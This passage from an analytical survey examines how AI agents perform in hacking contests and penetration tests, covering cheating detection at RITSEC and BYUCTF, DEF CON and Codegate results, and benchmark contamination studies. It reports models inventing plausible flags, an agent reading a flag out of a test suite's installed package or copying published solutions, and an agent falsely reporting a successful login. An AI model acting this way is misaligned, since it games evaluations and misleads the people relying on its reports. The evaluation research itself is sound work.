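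Squid Proxy Lovers tied with Veria Labs on points on BSidesSF's open scoreboard. At LakeCTF, which was held without AI, they scored 1,032 and came seventh, while .;,;., the team to which Veria Labs' founders belong, scored 1,829 and came second. The line-ups may have differed between the two contests.

### What RITSEC and BYUCTF found when they checked

RITSEC, a student security group at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried strict enforcement in its spring 2026 contest. Players could ask a model to explain a general idea but could not give it a problem's files. The organisers looked for three signs that a team had broken the rule.

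The organisers looked first at speed. They designed several problems to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a model almost no time, and measured how soon each team solved them after submitting the contest's opening flag. Many teams needed less than ten minutes. A separate rule required teams to submit flags as soon as they found them, so a suspiciously fast team could not claim to have saved them up. The organisers used timing to decide whom to question, and never disqualified anyone on timing alone.

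They then asked teams they found suspicious to explain their solutions. People who had done the work tended to answer with enthusiasm and opinions about the problem. Most of the others sent polished documents that read as if a model had written them, often with the model's code attached.

Invented flags were the clearest evidence. A model that cannot solve a problem will often make up a plausible flag in the right format, and some players submitted these without checking. No one working through the problem would arrive at the same string, so RITSEC disqualified those teams immediately. Most of its disqualifications were for invented flags.

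RITSEC removed a little over 100 of about 800 teams. Around 20 appealed, and the organisers reversed one decision. They had looked mainly at the top of the scoreboard and believed a wider search would have caught many more. Their methods probably also missed careful offenders, since a team can wait before submitting a flag, check it and learn to explain the solution. The organisers doubted whether the same methods would still work six months later.

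Two of the disqualified teams appeared to belong to AI developers. The organisers identified "jeanclaude" as a team of Anthropic staff, and another team said it was from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat. A team called jeanclaude had also come 25th at BSidesSF, with 5,468 points. If it was the same team, Anthropic's staff finished below at least two outside teams using the company's model.

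BYUCTF, a contest run by a team at Brigham Young University, also banned the use of AI to solve problems. According to *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), by one of its organisers, the first 21 teams on the scoreboard all broke the rules. The organisers had to disqualify 65 of the 75 teams they checked to find ten that had followed the rules.

That figure does not measure how many teams used AI, because the organisers often found AI use hard to prove and the most common cheating they detected did not involve it. Some OSINT problems limited guesses, and teams registered a second account to get more. Other teams shared flags. The organiser gives no breakdown of the 65 teams, but says that most were disqualified because of one member. BYUCTF had disqualified very few teams the year before, though the organiser admits that this may have been because nobody was looking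 for cheating.

RITSEC's count is therefore much better evidence about AI, even though BYUCTF's percentage is more striking. Enforcement took a lot of work at both contests. RITSEC's organisers reviewed the leading teams every few hours, and BYUCTF's organisers could not publish the results until days after the contest.

### Scoring how well a team does

OtterSec, the security firm behind the Save CTFs Fund, thinks bans on AI address the wrong problem. Jeopardy contests count each problem as either solved or unsolved, so every team whose agents can solve it gets the same result. The firm has committed $100,000 to contests that measure how well teams do compared with each other, whether or not they use AI.

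Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) report in *Skill or Shortcut?* that some researchers favour the existing attack-defence format because teams have to defend a live service and respond to opponents. OtterSec likes the idea but warns that preparation can matter more than finding flaws, because teams bring software that copies other people's attacks or disguises their own repairs. AI can speed up that work too.

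In June 2026 an OtterSec employee tested another approach, a problem that no flag ended and on which a team could always improve. Teams received a first-person shooter and had to work out how it communicated with its server, then write bots and cheats to beat the other teams. The problem's author says that the scores reflected effort well and that the teams found very different strategies, one of which exploited a weakness in the leading bot.

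The author was judging his own design, and he tried it on only one problem. He also admits that the problem rewarded tactics specific to the game and that he does not know how to apply the method to web security, cryptography or the exploitation of compiled programs. OtterSec has since announced The Last CTF, an on-site contest in Pittsburgh in February 2027. Teams will qualify by building a game, and the finalists will play one another's games.

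### The missing human baseline

Evaluators valued public contests partly because human scores came free. Data from picoCTF, the student contest in which Claude came 297th in 2025, show how much those scores have changed. Kearns and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs the contest, compared six years of results:

| Year | Hard problems solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between first and 50th place | Teams that finished within 24 hours |
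|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 each of the top 50 teams solved every problem. The median time before someone solved a hard problem was five minutes, down from about 40 in each of the two previous years. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard problem, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years.

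The university did not observe what software people used, so Kearns and colleagues infer the role of AI by ruling out other causes. They say the problems were about as difficult as before. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened.

Their argument against a more talented intake is weaker. They note that 41% of returning players improved their percentile after 2023, compared with 84% between 2021 and 2022. But stronger newcomers would have caused the same drop by pushing returning players down the rankings. The 84% figure may also be unusually high, since 2022 had an expanded track for beginners, and an influx of beginners would have raised everyone else's percentile. The five-minute solves are better evidence, because even a very talented group of students would be unlikely to get so much faster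 in a single year.

RITSEC's results support the same conclusion more directly. Of CTFtime's top 50 teams at the time, 36 entered, and the organisers disqualified 28 of those for using AI. In most cases, the organisers had evidence from the team's own submissions. These were established teams in a contest that explicitly banned AI solving, so it is unreasonable to assume that similar teams play without AI where the rules allow agents.

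An AI system's rank depends on how many of its opponents also use agents. For example, a hypothetical agent that beats 95% of unaided teams would come about sixth against 100 such teams. If 20 of those teams ran equally good agents, about ten of them would beat it, along with about four of the 80 unaided teams. It would then come about 15th, even though its ability had not changed.

The same mixture makes human performance look better than it is. An evaluator who used the top teams at BSidesSF 2026 as the standard for human experts would largely be comparing agents with other agents. Even the 2025 contests may not show how well people do without AI, because many players at BSidesSF that April had ChatGPT open, although chatbots then helped mainly with easy problems.

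An open contest can still show which problems an agent solved and how long it took. To compare the agent with people, evaluators could use scores from before 2023, when players had little useful AI, but those problems and their solutions may be in the models' training data. New problems avoid that risk, but evaluators would then need players who can be shown to have worked without AI. LakeCTF's final came close to providing such a group, but it had only 80 players, all from teams that had qualified, and its organisers had promised not to check for AI use.

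## The hardest contests: DEF CON CTF and Codegate

Claude entered DEF CON's qualifying round in April 2025 and solved nothing. At the final that August, a language model solved a problem called "ico" with very little human help, after skilled players had spent about four hours on it. By March 2026 agents could solve nearly every problem at an open contest such as BSidesSF, but Include Security still thought most DEF CON problems were beyond them. This made the hardest contests the most useful ones for finding what agents could not yet do.

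"Very little human help" describes only the last stage of the work on ico. After four hours, players have usually worked out what some parts of a problem do and which ideas fail. If the model received any of their notes or annotated files, it had a large head start over players who began from nothing. To separate the model's contribution from the players', the team would have had to give the same model a fresh copy of the problem. We also can't calculate a success rate from one success, because it leaves out the problems on which models made no progress.

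### A qualifier with declared AI policies

DEF CON appointed new organisers for 2026, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds. According to Georgia Tech, whose students play in the contest, this group had won the previous four finals under the name Maple Mallard Magistrates. One of its three member teams, PPP, won the 2016 final, in which Mayhem came last. Because the most successful team of recent years was writing the problems instead of competing, a team's place in 2026 is not directly comparable with its place in earlier years.

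The qualifier ran online from 22 to 24 May and attracted 686 teams. It used the jeopardy format but included two unusual categories, King of the Hill, in which teams keep competing for the best result on a shared task, and LiveCTF, in which players race one another head to head.

Teams also declared an AI policy. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), by members of a student group at a Brazilian university, gives a detailed account from one team, pwn de queijo. The team chose the label "HumanLedAi", which the group understood to fit rules that allowed AI assistance as long as people led the work. SECCON Beginners, a Japanese contest, has a similar label for human-led teams that use AI.

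The name "HumanLedAi" suggests that there were other options, perhaps for teams that used no AI or for entries that agents led. CloudLabs does not name any others or give results by category, so it is unclear whether the teams that relied most on agents did better than the rest. Even complete results would depend on what teams chose to declare, as KalmarCTF's second scoreboard did.

The label also covers very different amounts of AI use. Pwn de queijo brought together about 73 people from many Brazilian teams and universities, including at least one high-school student as well as professionals and faculty. Its sponsors supplied credit for Xiaomi's MiMo language models and access to experimental computers. The team solved 20 problems and came 28th, in the top 4.1%. That rank reflects the work of a large group of people and an unknown number of agents, but CloudLabs' accounts of two problems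 show more clearly what the people and the agents each contributed.

### Night-owl: a search that started from the wrong assumption

In "night-owl", teams received a 20-second radio recording. According to the problem's story, it came from a classroom system where students press buttons to answer quizzes and register attendance. The transmitter changed frequency every 1.25 seconds. The players worked out the pattern of 16 frequencies, corrected for the changes and found 68 short bursts, each with one main tone.

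A real classroom system has to transmit who pressed which button, so the players looked for student numbers and answers. They also compared the signal with iClicker, a commercial system, but its answer packets last about 0.58 milliseconds, while most of these tones lasted 25 to 35 milliseconds. They then checked whether each burst contained a finer signal, and their statistical comparison strongly favoured a single plain tone.

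An agent then tried to fit the tones to a set of evenly spaced frequencies. Its best fit had 32 frequencies, 391.7 Hz apart. A tone chosen from 32 can carry exactly five bits, so for a while the team treated the bursts as a five-bit alphabet.

The fit was weaker than it looked. The root-mean-square difference between the tones and the agent's nearest frequencies was about 81.5 Hz. For randomly scattered tones, a difference of about 113 Hz would be expected, which is the spacing between the agent's frequencies divided by √12. The agent had also adjusted that spacing to fit the tones, which would lower the error even if there were no pattern.

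When the players couldn't make sense of the five-bit symbols, they thought the remaining possibilities involved too much guessing for people to explore productively. They handed the search to agents, which tried grouping the bursts in different ways, reading the symbols as various codes and ciphers, and looking for a message in the timing. None of this produced stable text.

After the contest, a player from another team published the answer. Each burst stood for one character, and its tone gave the character's number in ASCII, the standard numbering of letters and symbols:

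character number = 95 + (tone in Hz + 2,250) ÷ 150.8, rounded to the nearest whole number

The number 95 stands for an underscore, whose tone is about −2,250 Hz relative to the centre of the channel. The first four characters of the message come out as follows:

| Tone (Hz) | Character number | Character |
|---:|---:|:---:|
| 155.52 | 111 | o |
| 1,367.25 | 119 | w |
| −290.27 | 108 | l |
| −2,219.80 | 95 | _ |

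Solvers then had to discard everything except lowercase letters and underscores. That left 24 of the 68 characters, which read "owl_sleeps_but_not_robin".

The correct spacing was 150.8 Hz, so the agent's was about 2.6 times too wide. Different letters would often have become the same five-bit symbol, and trying more ciphers on those symbols could not reliably recover the letters. The agents could test many possibilities quickly, but this error had excluded the answer from much of their search.

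The players made the first mistake by expecting the signal to carry the information a classroom system needs. CloudLabs considers night-owl a poor reverse-engineering problem because the signal contradicts the challenge's story. The complaint is fair, but it also makes night-owl weaker evidence of a limit on AI. Agents without the team's assumptions might have tried reading the tones as text much earlier.

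### Rfc1149a: reconstructing a missing cookie

The team had more success with "rfc1149a", named after an April Fools' internet standard for sending data by carrier pigeon. The organisers supplied photographs of paper strips covered in hexadecimal digits, the contents of packets the pigeons had supposedly carried. Many players typed in the digits by hand and checked one another's work through the night. Others put the packets in order and rebuilt the web pages inside them.

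The traffic came from a website with a page for the flag. To open that page, the team needed the administrator's session cookie, a code that a website uses to recognise a logged-in user. The server had sent the cookie in one of the packets, but that part of the packet was missing from the photographs. Some players looked for an ordinary flaw in the website instead and found nothing.

Henrique Marcomini, one of the players, realised that the packet's checksum still contained information about the missing cookie. The sender of a packet adds up its contents as 16-bit numbers and includes a value based on the total, so that the receiver can detect damage. If the team knew everything else in the packet, it could rule out any cookie that gave the wrong total.

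The cookie had eight characters, each with 16 possible values, which gives 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so each value matches an average of 65,536 cookies. The combinations are not spread evenly, and the checksum in this case matched 34,800. Trying all of those takes less than 12 minutes at 50 attempts a second, the limit CloudLabs used when it later repeated the search, compared with about 2.7 years for all 4.3 billion.

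The method failed at first because the packet's date was missing too. Web servers usually put the date and time in their replies, to the second, and one wrong digit changes the total. The team tried 23:16:01, a time from a nearby packet, but it was wrong. Marcomini then calculated 22:55:18 from a neighbouring packet's timestamp, but that was also wrong.

A player called itzin asked an agent to work out the time from the timestamps, counters that computers attach to their packets. The agent gave 22:20:21, almost 35 minutes earlier than Marcomini's result. With that time in the packet, the search produced a working cookie and the flag.

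CloudLabs could not repeat the last step when it wrote its report. The server rejected 34,599 of the 34,800 cookies, and the other 201 attempts got no usable reply. The administrator's session may have expired. The flag the team obtained during the contest is still good evidence that the agent's time was right.

The agent made a contribution that mattered, since a skilled player had tried a similar calculation and got it wrong. But people had typed in the data, thought of using the checksum and reduced the problem to one precise question, and they could test the answer at once. The scoreboard records all of this as one solve for the team. A fully autonomous entry would also have had to read the photographs accurately, and CloudLabs does not report whether anyone asked a model to do that.

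### The August 2026 final

Blue Water, an alliance of six teams, won the DEF CON final in Las Vegas with 578,103 points. It finished 27% ahead of the runner-up, 0x4b52, which had 454,797.

The final used the attack-defence format. Official play lasted about seven hours on each of the first two days and two and a half hours on the third. Teams could also work overnight, looking for flaws and improving their defences.

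The organisers added a rule that let a team recover some of the points for a stolen flag if it found the flag in recordings of its network traffic. This gave teams a reason to trace how attackers got flags out. Kevin Stevens, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, built and ran a service for Blue Water that searched its traffic for stolen flags.

Several problems involved technology invented for the contest, including a programming language made of bird emojis, a new computer architecture, and a version of the web with its own "bird HTTP" and "bird CSS". In others, teams had to protect the 1994 browser Netscape Navigator, enter bots that competed against one another, or smuggle data out through patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation of growing and dying cells.

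Georgia Tech credits the students and does not mention AI. The finalists probably used some, since RITSEC had caught many leading teams using AI that spring, so the result does not show that people beat agents. It also does not show how much agents helped, because Georgia Tech does not say which problems each team solved or how.

A more specialised contest at the same conference was easier to finish. AUTOCRYPT, a South Korean security company, came first of 83 teams in the Car Hacking Village's contest and was the first to solve every problem, taking 25 of the 50 hours available. It had come third in 2025. In a press release published by CybersecAsia (2026), the company credits a combination of AI analysis and expert judgment. It has an interest in advertising both and does not separate their effects. Still, its result suggests that experts working with AI can solve every problem in a contest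 even when the subject is specialised.

### Codegate's AI hacker

Two weeks before DEF CON, an AI system competed in the final of Codegate, a long-running international contest in Seoul. KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, built the system with the Codegate Security Forum, which helps run the event. According to the contest's CTFtime page, the online preliminary was a jeopardy contest on 28 March. It had 3,333 entrants from 88 countries.

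The general final lasted 24 hours and had 20 teams: the previous year's winner and the top 19 from the preliminary. The junior final was for individuals under 19 and lasted 12 hours. The "AI hacker" played in both as an invited guest, so it did not have to qualify and could not win a prize.

It came 18th of 21 entries in the general final and second in the junior final, where it beat 19 of the 20 finalists, according to 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, a report for ZDNet Korea.

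The human teams at Codegate were far stronger than those CAI faced when it placed 20th in AI vs. Humans, since at least 19 of the 20 had come through a large preliminary. Although 18th of 21 looks much worse than 20th in the larger field, beating three of these teams could take more skill than beating hundreds of casual ones. The three teams may also have had a bad day.

The gap between the two finals is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The junior problems were presumably easier, but the AI's opponents there also worked alone. A system that can attempt several problems at once has a clear advantage over one teenager with 12 hours, and a much smaller one over a team with 24 hours.

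#### Seventh place after four hours

The AI's rank changed a great deal on the first day of the general final, according to a second report by the same journalist, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026).

| Time since the start | The AI's rank |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18th, with 750 points |
| 4 hours | 7th, after briefly standing higher |
| 24 hours | 18th |

This resembles Claude's fast start and later fall in Airbnb's contest. But a representative of Hancom Group, which ran the Codegate event, told the journalist early on that many teams had solved problems and were holding back the flags while they checked their work. One team had submitted no flags after four hours. So the AI's seventh place may have overstated how well it was doing even then.

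Codegate also used dynamic scoring, so the AI could have lost places overnight because it had stopped solving problems, because its earlier solves were losing value, or both. The times of its solves would help separate these causes, but 김 gives only its rank and one early score. Early ranks were also an unreliable guide to how human teams would finish. Infobahn led with 3,296 points after half an hour but was fourth by the four-hour mark and finished outside the top three.

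#### How autonomous was it, and whom did it play?

According to 김, the AI analysed the problems, planned its strategy and looked for flaws without human intervention, which would make it an autonomous entry. This is weaker evidence than a published log, because the organisers helped to build the system. An outside company, Enki WhiteHat, wrote all the problems, which reduces the risk that the developers had tuned the system to them. 김's reports do not name the system's models or give the number of problems it solved.

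The human teams also used AI, although The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) presents the entry as a contest between machine speed and human intuition. 유's Newsway article *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026) reports that strategies for combining several AI models decided who won. The winner was BunkyoWesterns, a Japanese team that also formed part of Blue Water at DEF CON.

A team could have done this with software like Veria Labs' system at BSidesSF. Its players could also have chosen which model to use, checked the results and taken over when every model was stuck.

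유 writes that observers found the AI's result disappointing and thought the AI still could not match human strategy and judgment on complex problems. Its rank is consistent with that, but it was one autonomous system competing against AI-augmented teams, so some of the difference could come from the human teams' better models, larger budgets or more practised harnesses. A better test of human judgment would be to enter the winning team's agents again without human help.

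### Which problems still resist agents, and why

None of these contests published agents' solve rates by problem type, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. It suggests several reasons an agent might fail.

One difficulty is a lack of feedback. An agent attacking a website can learn something from the reply to each request, even when the attack fails. In night-owl, reading the tones the wrong way produced nonsense, with no sign of how close the attempt was. Without that feedback, an agent can keep trying variations of a bad idea until its budget runs out. Night-owl is slight evidence for the disputed claim that models are bad at guesswork, though the team's human players also failed to solve it.

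Problems that begin with pictures or physical objects are also difficult, because most harnesses are built around text. In rfc1149a, for example, a misread digit could have spoiled the calculation. Qiushi and colleagues had similar trouble with images at BearcatCTF. This limit may be temporary, since models are getting better at reading images and developers can add tools for it. Air-gapped equipment like Ph0wn's is a more lasting obstacle.

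When a contest uses invented languages and computer architectures, as the DEF CON final did, a model can't rely on solutions from its training, but it can still read the instructions, write small test programs and learn from the results. People also start with no knowledge of an emoji language. Novelty should therefore hurt a model most where it would otherwise have depended on recall, though there is no evidence from the 2026 final of how large that effect was.

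In attack-defence contests, opponents respond, so a team also has to repair its software without breaking it and notice when someone gets in another way. Claude's agents struggled with related tasks in the college defence contests, but those had different rules from DEF CON's, so the results only suggest how agents would do there.

King of the Hill problems and battles between bots use the kind of relative scoring that OtterSec favours. Agents can compete and may win, but the results still separate strong entries from weak ones even when agents can solve every task.

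### Contests for agents alone

Organisers can avoid the question of who did the work by letting only agents touch the targets. At DEF CON in August 2026, the AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the conference, planned a contest of this kind. AI Village's *HalCTF* sets out the rules:

1. A team of up to five people builds an agent and packages it as a container, a file with the agent's software and everything it needs to run.
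2. The team uploads the container, which may be no larger than 1.5 GB.
3. The agent attacks the targets and submits flags by itself within a fixed period.
4. Whenever it needs a language model, it sends its request to a central service that the organisers run.

The central service makes HalCTF a better test of harnesses than an open contest. If every team has access to the same models, the ranking depends more on how well the agents use them. A team could still gain an advantage by making far more requests than the others unless requests are limited, and the announcement does not mention such limits.

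The rules are also stronger evidence of autonomy than a developer's assurance that nobody intervened, but they do not remove people altogether. Each run needs a newly built container, which implies that a team can enter more than once. Its members could see where an agent failed, rewrite its instructions and resubmit it. Each run would be autonomous, but some of the agent's success on a later run could come from what people learned in between.

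Before HalCTF, Tencent Cloud held a contest in November 2025 in which teams had to build language-model agents for fully automated attacks. It had 238 teams and ran for seven days, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025). The AI Village calls HalCTF the first competition of its kind, which is true only if that kind is defined narrowly.

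The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended at DEF CON in August 2025, is another predecessor. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the entrants' autonomous systems found and repaired flaws in the kind of open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. Team Atlanta won. Shellphish, which had used its own machine alongside human players in 2016, was among the seven finalists. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research Shellphish used, reports that the finalists had a combined detection rate of 77%, which counts a flaw if any of the seven systems found it. A typical system probably found fewer.

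These contests can show which agent performs best under the same conditions, but no human teams work on the same problems. A win therefore doesn't show whether a system is far below or well above the standard of a DEF CON finalist. Codegate puts a labelled AI entry on its main scoreboard, which is more useful for comparing AI with human teams, provided the organisers also record how those teams use AI.

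### Since August 2026

DEF CON CTF and Codegate are annual, so neither has yet tested the models released since the summer. The most recent relevant event is South Korea's AI Hacking Defence Contest, whose organisers presented the prizes on 2 December 2026. *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (안, 2026) reports that 260 teams entered and 40 reached the final, where they used four AI models developed in South Korea. In one hidden mission, the finalists had to build agents that could analyse and solve security tasks by themselves.

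Dropper, a team from the security company AhnLab, won. *AI해킹대회 우승팀 "독파모, 조금 더 발전하면 충분히 신뢰"* (박, 2026) reports that one of its members, Lee Jeong-uk, thought the Korean models could be trusted after a little more development. This suggests that even the winners saw a need to check the models' work. His comment is weak evidence about the strongest models available elsewhere, and because every finalist had AI, the contest did not test whether agents could beat people working without it.

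## What live tests show that fixed test suites cannot, and the reverse

The usual argument for entering an agent in a live contest is that it cannot have memorised unpublished problems. How much this matters depends on how much memorisation raised scores on old problems. Several research groups have tried to measure this effect, and others have compared agents with people under more controlled conditions than a contest or bug-bounty program allows.

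### How much old problems inflate scores

Researchers at KAIST built *CTFusion*, a test that uses live hacking contests. Giving each agent its own account would fill the scoreboard with extra teams, but agents sharing one account could see each other's solves. The researchers therefore put a relay between the agents and the contest's website. It shows each agent only its own progress and passes on only the first correct flag for each problem.

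Researchers tested two research agents and three models in five contests from 2025. The agents solved 6.3% of the live problems, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, a fixed suite of problems from 2017 to 2023. The gap may exist because the models' training data included solutions to the older problems, or because the new problems were harder.

To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers told one agent to avoid prior knowledge of the old problems and rely on its own reasoning. With two of the models, it then solved 35 out of 360 instead of 49, a drop of 29%. This is weak evidence that memory helped, because a model could read the instruction as ruling out ordinary security knowledge too. The drop is also only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent, so chance could explain it.

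*PentestEval* (2025), a fixed test that covers the separate stages of a penetration test, instead compares a model's scores on flaws that became public before its training data ended with its scores on later or undisclosed flaws. A higher score on the older flaws would suggest that the model remembers them, though they might be easier. The test also gives every model the relevant information about a flaw, so remembering it is less of an advantage.

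Newer models seldom seem to produce a flag straight from memory. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 problems from four fixed suites. The agents found 1,056 flags, and reviewers concluded that the model had recalled the flag itself in only nine cases. But a model might also remember how someone else solved a problem and then carry out the attack. The log would still show a genuine attack, so memory may have helped in more than nine cases.

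### New problems and familiar techniques

A new problem does not always require a new idea. One cryptography problem in the 2025 student contest that Xi and colleagues ran used RSA, a common encryption method. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and finding those primes is normally impractical. In this problem, two keys shared a prime, which is the greatest common divisor of their large numbers and which a computer can calculate almost instantly. For example, the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, and dividing each number by 7 gives the other primes, 11 and 13.

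An author could change this problem's numbers and story every year so that no model could recall the flag, but any model that knew the technique would still solve it. Of the 22 teams with valid solutions in that contest, 18 solved it. Using a known technique is not cheating, since people also learn from old contests, but a good score on unseen problems does not show that an agent can invent an attack. The languages and computer architectures that DEF CON's organisers made up for their 2026 final come closer to testing that ability.

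Another weakness of fixed suites is that agents with web access can look up solutions that players have published. When the KAIST researchers gave an agent a search tool, its success rate on the old problems rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. If those figures cover all three models on 180 problems, they correspond to 68 and 130 solves. The logs contained 63 attempts to copy a flag and eight to use a written solution. In one case the agent installed the suite's software package and read the flag from it. The researchers don't report how many of these attempts worked, but copying could account for most of the 62 extra solves.

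An evaluator can switch off web search to keep an agent from finding posted solutions, but this handicaps the agent, since people look things up constantly while hacking. During a live contest an agent can search freely because nobody has posted the solutions yet. This protection ends with the contest, whereas a private test suite can stay protected for longer, although outsiders cannot inspect its problems.

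### Whether the agent did the work

An agent can also find a flag without doing what the problem was supposed to test, for example by listing the readable text in a file. That was the intended solution to one problem at the Dragos contest, but elsewhere it may be an oversight by the problem's author.

Milner and colleagues found evidence of a real attack in the logs for only 62–87% of flags, depending on the suite. This standard is strict, since reviewers judged that the agents had worked out 115 of the flags by reasoning alone, which any contest would rightly accept. These probably make up a large part of the flags that lost credit. Requiring an attack lowered every model's score by 17–23% and changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change, though with six models a few swaps have a large effect on this figure.

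The study also shows that scores on the same fixed suite are not always comparable. The median model found the flag in 36% of attempts on Cybench, but Muse Spark 1.1 has solved 92.9% of the same suite. The set-up probably explains part of the gap, since Milner and colleagues used one research harness and stopped each attempt after $3 of model use.

Organisers of live contests can ask for logs too, as Xi and colleagues did. In the main track of their 2025 contest, teams had ten days to solve 16 problems and could choose how much of the work to leave to AI. Of the 38 teams that took part, 22 submitted at least one valid solution.

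| How the team worked | Teams | Average problems solved | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People directing a model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| People and agent together | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The first average may be too low, because the counts for individual problems add up to 54 solves for those 17 teams, or 3.2 each. The order is the same either way. But only five teams used agents, and people who can build an agent probably know more about security and programming. The averages also leave out the 16 teams that submitted nothing valid. Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to autonomy.

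The logs are more informative than the averages. One team's script for the shared-prime problem did the correct calculations, then printed a flag that someone had typed into the code. In another entry, a person told a supposedly autonomous agent which two weaknesses to exploit. Both entries would have received credit on an ordinary scoreboard. The organisers rejected eight submissions for such reasons over two years, six of them in 2025.

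### Agents and AI-assisted students on the same problems

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) combined a live contest with a controlled test in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They held a 24-hour event at a university with 17 new problems worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant that recorded their conversations. The researchers separately ran four agents on the same problems, each with three Claude models, and gave every combination up to three attempts per problem. The table shows how many problems each combination solved.

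| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A company that enters a contest normally reveals the result for only one combination of model and harness. Here, the number of problems solved ranged from three to 12 when only the harness changed, and also when only the model changed. The weakest agents relied on custom commands or a fixed set of tools, while the strongest could install whatever they needed.

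The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $95. Tang and colleagues report that it reached this score after about four hours of running time. Its average times for all the problems, including those it failed, add up to nearly 15 hours, so the four-hour figure does not cover the whole run.

Its developers then returned to the five unsolved problems and gave the agent occasional help. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it first. On one of them, the agent had wasted its budget trying to open a program that needed a graphical display. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and later suggested searching the code more widely. This shows small interventions can matter a great deal, but the developers already knew which problems the agent had failed to solve, and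 it might have solved one of them on another unaided attempt.

The comparison with humans also has limits. The study had no group that worked without AI, and it does not establish what the other 54 players used. Most participants were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered a CTF. Participants often gave the assistant a whole problem, and they reviewed and rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested. The agents therefore beat most teams of students who had a chatbot, and some of those students mainly relayed messages between the chatbot and their computers.

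### Agents and professionals on a working network

Bounty programs offer real targets, but participants can choose different ones. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) gave ten professionals and several agents the same target, a university network with about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor creates specialised agents as needed and a separate component tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it.

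They scored each valid flaw as follows:

score = difficulty of finding it + difficulty of exploiting it + severity points

Severity scores ranged from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw. Exploiting a flaw added all its exploitation points to the total, but confirming it without exploiting it subtracted a fifth of them. For example, a hypothetical high-severity flaw worth 5 points for severity, 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation would earn 14 points with an exploit (5 + 4 + 5) and 8 without one (5 + 4 − 1).

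| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score | Place out of 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 | 3 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

The second place of the better version of ARTEMIS depends little on the scoring formula, because it also ranks second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid flaws. But its reports were less reliable than those of most professionals, eight of whom submitted nothing false. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server answered "200 OK", when the server had sent it back to the login page.

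The most useful comparison is between ARTEMIS and CyAgent when both ran GPT-5. On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the problems and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS's score was nearly three times CyAgent's. CyAgent stopped in under two hours, while ARTEMIS could summarise its progress and keep working for 16 hours, though the researchers counted only the first ten. Cybench's short, separate problems gave little sign of this advantage. But each agent ran only once on the network, so luck may explain part of the gap.

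The real network also revealed strengths and weaknesses that a problem author might not have planned for. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. The professionals gave up on an old server whose encryption modern browsers rejected, whereas ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. When the researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so it could often carry out attacks that it had not tried without them.

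The researchers' cost comparison is less favourable to ARTEMIS than it sounds. They compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, and neither ARTEMIS figure includes the pay of the person who watched the agents throughout.

The test was also easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The staff fixed all the flaws before the researchers published, so nobody can test a newer model on the network as it was.

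Fixed tests can imitate some of this realism. *CTFExplorer* (2026) presents agents with several web targets at once, so they must decide where to start and when to give up. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a wider move towards tests with several connected machines, attacks that build on one another and active defences.

### What a single live result leaves out

A contest entry is usually one run, which says little about how reliably an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent completes a task in every one of *n* runs. The lowest success rate at which that would still happen one time in 20 is

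L = 0.05^(1/n)

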